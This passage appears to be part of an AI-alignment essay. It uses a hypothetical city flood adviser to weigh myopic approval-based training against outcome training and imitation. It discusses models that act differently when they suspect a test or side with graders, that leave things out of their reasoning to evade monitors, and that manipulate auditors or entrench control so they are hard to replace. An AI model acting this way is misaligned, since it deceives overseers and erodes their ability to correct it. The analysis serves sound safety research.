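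Højmark and colleagues show that this can spoil such a test. When they openly stated the conflict between grader and user, one model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that. Another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap. An adviser that pursues high ratings in later years has a similar reason to turn down the trade, because a city that sees it accept will probably not use it.

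A refusal is weaker evidence if the adviser may suspect a test, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a builder thinks there is a 20% chance that the adviser pursues later approval. An adviser without that aim refuses a given offer 99% of the time. An adviser with it refuses 95% of the time if it suspects a test and 10% of the time if it doesn't. If it never suspects a test, one refusal lowers the builder's estimate from 20% to about 2.5%. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, one refusal lowers the estimate only to about 19%. More refusals of the same kind add little, because an adviser that suspects a test has the same reason to refuse each time.

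Acceptance is still informative when the adviser suspects a test. Either it has failed to hide its aim or it thinks the testers want to see long-term thinking, and the table of motives can help to show which. A builder should therefore treat acceptance as a reason to reject the adviser and refusal as weak evidence in its favour.

Reading the adviser's reasoning helps less than it used to. AISI reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their working, and have become better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

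Looking inside the model may help more. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. A builder with access to the adviser's internals could suppress its awareness of being graded and make the offers again. If the adviser then accepts trades it had refused before, it probably refused them to look good to the grader.

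The builder can also hide the offers in ordinary work. For example, a routine report can let the adviser choose between gauges when only one choice will make next year's wall look better. Such offers take longer to write and are harder to score, but they resemble the decisions the adviser will face.

The results, like those of the panel audits, should stay out of the training reward. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against reward-seeking may only change what a model believes graders want in that setting. An adviser penalised for accepting the trade may just learn to recognise the offer, and the builder could then no longer rely on the test to detect whether it pursues later approval.

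## Working through advice on a forty-year decision

Suppose the flood adviser has passed every test the builder could devise, and the city starts using it. The adviser proposes a forty-year plan in pieces that the panel rates separately. It then makes recommendations every five years and suggests small revisions each year in between. Myopic training should bring the city four benefits: the adviser gets no credit for shaping later ratings, has no reason to preserve its own position, doesn't tamper in ways that take several steps, and is easy to correct. How much the city benefits depends on what the panel approves.

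### Picking the best of 100 plans

The adviser drafts 100 plans and the city adopts the one with the highest rating. Every rating contains some error, and the error in the highest rating is usually in the plan's favor. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the chosen option is on average worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. In their simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is then 0.85 on average.

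The following illustration applies this to the flood plans, with invented numbers. The plans' true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each rating is the plan's true value plus an independent error with a standard deviation of σ. The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages 2.51, which gives

$$\text{expected true value of the chosen plan} = \frac{2.51}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

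| Standard deviation of the error | Average rating of the chosen plan | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 7.93 | 0.79 |

With an error of 3, nine tenths of the winning rating is luck. The chosen plan is still better on average than one picked at random, which would be worth 0 on average, but about one time in five it turns out to be worth less than 0. Independent errors therefore make the adviser less useful but don't bias its advice against the city. The panel should expect a plan rated 7.93 to be worth about 0.79, and check that this is enough to justify the cost of changing course.

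Now suppose that panel members also like things that do nothing for safety, such as a handsome promenade or a confident summary. A plan's rating is then its true value plus its appeal. Appeal has a standard deviation of 3, like the larger error above, but it costs substance, because money spent on the promenade can't go on pumps. If each extra point of appeal comes with an average loss of b points of true value, the result is

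$$\text{expected true value of the chosen plan} = 2.51 \times \frac{1-9b}{\sqrt{10-18b}}$$

| True value lost per point of appeal (b) | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.05 | 0.46 |
| 0.11 | about 0 |
| 0.20 | −0.79 |

The chosen plan becomes worse than average once each point of appeal lowers substance by more than a ninth of a point. A panel could easily miss a trade-off that small. It has this effect because appeal varies three times as much as true value, so the highest rating mostly goes to the most appealing plan. If appeal varied less than true value, the chosen plan could not fall below average in this model.

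Choosing from more drafts makes either result more extreme. With 10,000 drafts instead of 100, the chosen plan's average value rises from 0.79 to 1.22 if the errors are independent, but falls from −0.79 to −1.22 if b is 0.20. The city should find out which kind of error its panel makes before asking a faster adviser for more drafts.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result about objectives that leave out something people care about. If everything people value competes for limited resources, then under certain conditions a system that keeps optimising such an objective eventually leaves them arbitrarily worse off than when it started. Their example is a recommender system with four equally valuable attributes whose squares can't add up to more than 100.

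The same limit can apply to a city that values flood protection, low costs, wetlands and settled neighbourhoods. If each starts at 5, the total is 20. Suppose the panel rates only flood protection and low costs, and the adviser raises both scores as far as the limit allows. Each rises to 7.07, while wetlands and neighbourhoods fall to 0. The total for the two values the panel rates rises from 10 to 14.1, but the city's total falls from 20 to 14.1.

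In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, the total improves at first and falls later, so a few good years don't prove that the panel is asking about everything that matters. The two researchers also show that people can avoid the loss, at least in theory, by updating the objective at regular intervals as conditions change. The city could do this in its yearly revisions, but only if someone is keeping count of the wetlands.

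The city could also search less hard for the highest-rated plan. Farquhar and colleagues discuss quantilization, in which a system aims to do fairly well instead of as well as possible. Picking at random from the ten highest-rated plans would reduce the average loss in the bad case from 0.79 to about 0.55, and reduce the gain in the good case by the same amount. This is a reasonable precaution if the city doesn't know which case it is in, though Farquhar and colleagues note that it is hard to decide how good is good enough. Rating the claims without the adviser's pitch addresses the cause more directly, at least when a plan's appeal comes from the writing.

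### A plan that makes the city depend on its adviser

Suppose the winning plan includes a control room where the adviser's software opens and closes the flood gates, using sensors that the adviser selected. The software responds faster than human operators could, and an independent engineer agrees that the design is sound. The panel gives the plan a high rating for good reasons.

The city now needs the adviser to keep the sea out, even though myopic training worked in the sense that the adviser got no credit for any influence the control room would later bring it. The adviser may not care about its own position at all. *Abstract approval-direction* adds that an approval-directed agent won't try to make future AI systems share its assumptions, because it leaves that question to the overseer too.

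Ten years later, the panel considers replacing the adviser with a better one. Changing the software would put the gates out of action for two years. With a 1% chance each year of a flood that does 2 billion dollars of damage, the expected cost is 40 million dollars. If the new adviser's advice would be worth 30 million dollars more than the old one's, a sensible panel keeps the old one. Christiano's argument that an approval-directed agent shuts down when its overseer wants it to is still correct, but the panel, which is the overseer here, no longer wants the adviser to shut down.

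The city can therefore correct its decision easily only if it has already paid for the means to do so. Manual controls costing 5 million dollars would have made the replacement worthwhile. The panel should ask for them when it rates the control room, because they are much harder to add once the gates are in daily use.

Ngo's berry-collecting agent raises the same problem. Tools, land and influence all lead to more berries, so the overseer would approve of acquiring them. AI safety researchers call acquiring such things a convergent instrumental subgoal, because it helps with almost any goal. Shah replies that the overseer would disapprove of a harmful strategy. This is a good answer for a coup, but it helps less with a control room, which the panel can see clearly and likes.

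Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, replied differently. A system that maximises an imperfect measure of whether Turner has a fun day might take over the world to do it. But if the system takes whatever actions Turner expects to lead to a fun adventure, Turner judges each action separately. The policy would then be dangerous only if many roughly independent approvals added up to something dangerous, which Turner thought was possible but wasn't convinced would happen.

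Turner also objected that Ngo's argument, which shows that any approval function has an equivalent reward function, proves too much. Random ratings could be converted into rewards in the same way, but an agent that follows random ratings isn't seeking power, so what matters is how the overseer arrives at the ratings. Ngo answered that the approvals are not independent of one another, because the overseer judges every action by whether it will lead to a fun adventure.

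The size of the risk depends heavily on whether the panel's mistakes are independent. Suppose the adviser would become dangerously hard to remove only if the panel approved five things: its sensors, its control of the gates, an exclusive forecasting contract, sole custody of the tide records, and authority to spend emergency funds. Suppose also that the panel has a 20% chance of wrongly approving each one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they all come from a single belief, such as that the defences work better when one system runs everything, the chance is 20%.

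A flood panel is probably closer to Ngo's case, because the same members ask the same question about every recommendation, and giving the adviser more control may improve flood safety each time. The city can make Turner's assumption more realistic by asking a separate body, such as the elected council, to judge only how hard each recommendation would make it to replace the adviser. That body needs a running list of everything the adviser already controls, because no single recommendation shows the total.

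In their post about MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe an agent that thinks about its own goals and picks a single action that commits its future selves to those goals. Training gives the agent no incentive to do this, and they don't think it will necessarily happen. The control room commits the city in much the same way even if the adviser never reasons this way.

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes expects explanations written for auditors to become more elaborate over time, then subtly manipulative, and false where auditors can't check them. He considers this much less bad than manipulating auditors into helping an AI escape, and accepts Karnofsky's view that it isn't the kind of behaviour that leads to AI getting out of control. The two kinds of manipulation are harder to separate when the proposal concerns the adviser's own powers. A misleading explanation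 of why only its software can run the gates would earn the adviser a high rating today and leave it in charge for decades.

Protection against multi-step tampering is more reliable, since a claim about the tide gauge earns the adviser no credit for a later low wall. The adviser may still recommend the sheltered gauge because it is cheap and has a long record, and the panel may agree. Each later recommendation should therefore list the earlier approvals it relies on, so that the panel can rate them again with the new use in mind. The panel may judge a gauge that was good enough for harbour traffic differently when setting the height of a wall.

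### Yearly revisions

After ten years, much of what panel members know about the city's defences will have come from the adviser's reports. The adviser has no incentive to plan for this, but this reliance on its reports can still slow the correction of mistakes.

Suppose the panel's estimate of future sea level is 30 centimetres too low, and outside measurements would close a fifth of the remaining gap each year. After ten years the error would be about 3 centimetres. But an adviser trained to win the panel's approval may repeat the panel's estimate in its reports. If such reports make up half of what members read and halve the yearly correction, the error after ten years is about 10 centimetres. If they make up nine tenths and cut the correction by nine tenths, the error is about 25 centimetres. The numbers are invented, but a real panel could see the same effect without anyone trying to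 deceive it. Members should therefore get some of their evidence directly from tide stations and outside engineers.

Advice can also change who does the rating. In the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues built, showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who didn't like what they saw visited less often. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. A sea wall could have a similar effect, since people who trust walls may move in behind it and people who don't trust them may move inland. The next panel of residents would then like walls more than the last one did.

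Krueger and colleagues also found that selecting among recommenders made people's interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy, and less accurate ones caused less change than recommenders trained without selection. Testing an early, weak version of an adviser could therefore miss this problem even if later versions have it.

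In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when a system can change what people want. In one example, a user named Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want more of them if he became a believer. The system loses 100 points when it first shows them to him, then earns 100 points at every later step. A system with a horizon of one step would only lose points, so it doesn't show them to him. Over two steps the system would break even, and over three it would gain.

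Clickbait, by contrast, earns clicks now and damages users' trust later, so a recommender with a one-step horizon always chooses it, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. For a city, the equivalent might be adding a little to a popular wall every year until no money is left for moving people out of the lowest streets. A myopically trained adviser will recommend this unless the panel foresees the shortfall. Far-sighted approval is meant to supply that foresight, but yearly revisions make the shortfall harder to foresee, because each addition is cheap and the total cost only becomes obvious when someone adds them up.

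People's values will also change for ordinary reasons. The panel in 2026 may care most about harbour views, and the panel in 2046 about wetlands. If the builder keeps training on the 2026 ratings, the adviser will keep favouring harbour views after the panel's priorities have changed. If the builder uses only the latest ratings, the adviser will follow the new values, including any that its own advice helped to create. Pooling twenty years of ratings would average the preferences of panels that wanted different things. Each rating should at least carry its date and the panel's reasons, so that whoever retrains the adviser can see what they are combining.

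Carroll and colleagues warn that regular retraining may not undo such influence, because people whose preferences have changed may sincerely ask for more of the same. They compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count, and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious rules allows a policy only if a person would prefer it to doing nothing under every set of preferences they might come to hold. Few flood plans would pass, since someone always loses a view or a street. The rule is more useful as a warning sign. If a recommendation appeals only to people who already live behind the wall, the panel should find out why.

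As results come in, the builder will also be tempted to reward the adviser for them. Suppose the city thinks its new defences are equally likely to have a 1% or a 3% chance of failing each year. The chance of five years without a flood is 95% if the yearly risk is 1%, and 86% if it is 3%. After five dry years, the city should therefore be only about 53% confident that the risk is 1%. Rewarding the adviser for those dry years would treat weak evidence as a success, and would restore its incentive to influence whatever the city measures.

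Ought explains why builders find it hard to resist training a whole system on a single measure. When a system is made of understandable steps, this training can almost always improve the measure, but the steps gradually stop meaning what they used to. Ought imagines a system that protects against this by rejecting any change justified only by a better overall score. A city could impose the same rule on the builders of its adviser. They could still use five years of tide measurements to correct the sea-level forecast, but not to grade the adviser.

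### Plans that nobody can follow

A panel that approves only what it understands will turn down some excellent plans, the equivalents of AlphaGo's move 37. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the move was good because Go defines winning perfectly. When the reward may be wrong, a plan that people don't understand may be brilliant or may be exploiting an error in the reward, and they can't always tell which.

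Byrnes thinks this kind of training could make advanced AI far less capable, perhaps so much so that it couldn't do anything significant. Like Byrnes's worry about long-term desires, this may not apply to language models. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah think the loss of capability is worth accepting for sufficiently superhuman systems. They say their agents can still do things people can't, by working faster and on a larger scale, or by thinking of a new strategy and explaining why it would work.

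If the flood adviser's panel refuses to consider plans it can't follow, the loss depends on how good those plans are. In the selection example with an error of 1, suppose the panel can't follow 20 of the 100 plans. If those 20 are no better than the rest on average, refusing them only lowers the chosen plan's expected value from 1.77 to 1.72. The loss is larger if the adviser's best plans are also the hardest to follow, which may well happen when the adviser knows much more than the panel.

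Even then, the city has to consider what happens if a strange plan is wrong. Suppose a plan would save 300 million dollars if it works but cost 2 billion if it has a hidden flaw. It is worth adopting only if the chance of a flaw is below about 13%. A panel that can't follow the plan has little basis for judging whether that chance is 5% or 25%. The city also can't test the plan through repeated trials, as AlphaGo's developers could test its play over many games, because it will build the barrier only once.

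Refusing a plan doesn't have to be final. The panel can ask the adviser to split it into parts, have an opposing adviser attack each one, or test one on a short stretch of coast. If engineers come to understand why the plan works, the panel can approve it at the next revision, and the city loses a few years instead of the whole idea. This doesn't help with a plan that works only at full size or only if the city starts at once. A city that expects many such plans would give up a lot by using approval-directed training, but it would also be the most exposed to mistakes it couldn't detect.

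### Outcome training and imitation for the same task

A builder could instead train the flood adviser with ordinary RL in a simulator, or train it to imitate a veteran planner. Each method handles the same difficulties differently:

| | Outcome training in a simulator | Imitation of a veteran planner | Myopic training on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good plan nobody would have thought of | Learns it if the simulator rewards it | Doesn't learn it | Learns it if the panel can see why it is good |
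| The sheltered tide gauge | Learns to use it if the simulator scores walls by that gauge | Uses it if the planner does | Gets no credit for the low wall it makes possible later |
| Persuasive reports | Gets no reward for them if the simulator contains no panel | Writes as persuasively as the planner | Gets a reward for them |
| Control of the flood gates | Seeks it if this lowers simulated damage | Asks for as much as the planner would | Asks for as much as the panel approves |

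Outcome training is the only one of the three methods that could find a flood defence as surprising as move 37. The simulations of Manhattan's defences suggest it could also save a lot of money. But the adviser would be just as good at finding surprising ways to exploit the simulator's mistakes, and the panel couldn't tell those exploits from real discoveries. Outcome training makes most sense for narrow questions where engineers can check the simulator against events, such as how early to close the gates before a storm.

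Imitation removes the reward for winning over the panel, which is a serious advantage for an adviser that mostly writes reports. It also limits the city to plans the planner would have produced. A veteran planner who has relied on the harbour gauge for thirty years would pass that habit on, and it might be harder to correct in the adviser than in the planner.

Approval leaves room for better ideas than the planner's, but Shah's defence of it suggests that the gain may be modest. Shah expects the overseer, with AI help, to be more capable than the agent but much slower, so the main reason to train the agent is speed. A city that makes one large decision every five years has time to let the panel and its AI tools decide directly. Speed matters more when searching thousands of possible drafts, but that is also where a small preference for appealing plans does the most damage.

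Ought suggests a compromise for its business adviser that would also suit the city. The system imitates decisions that people made on foresight alone, and uses predicted long-term results only to choose between options that look about equally good. The flood panel could approve a handful of plans it understands and then use the simulator to rank them. The simulator might still rank a plan too high because of an error in its model of the coast, but the panel would already have found that plan acceptable. The builder would have to keep the simulator's ranking out of the adviser's reward, or the adviser would learn to write plans that the simulator overrates.
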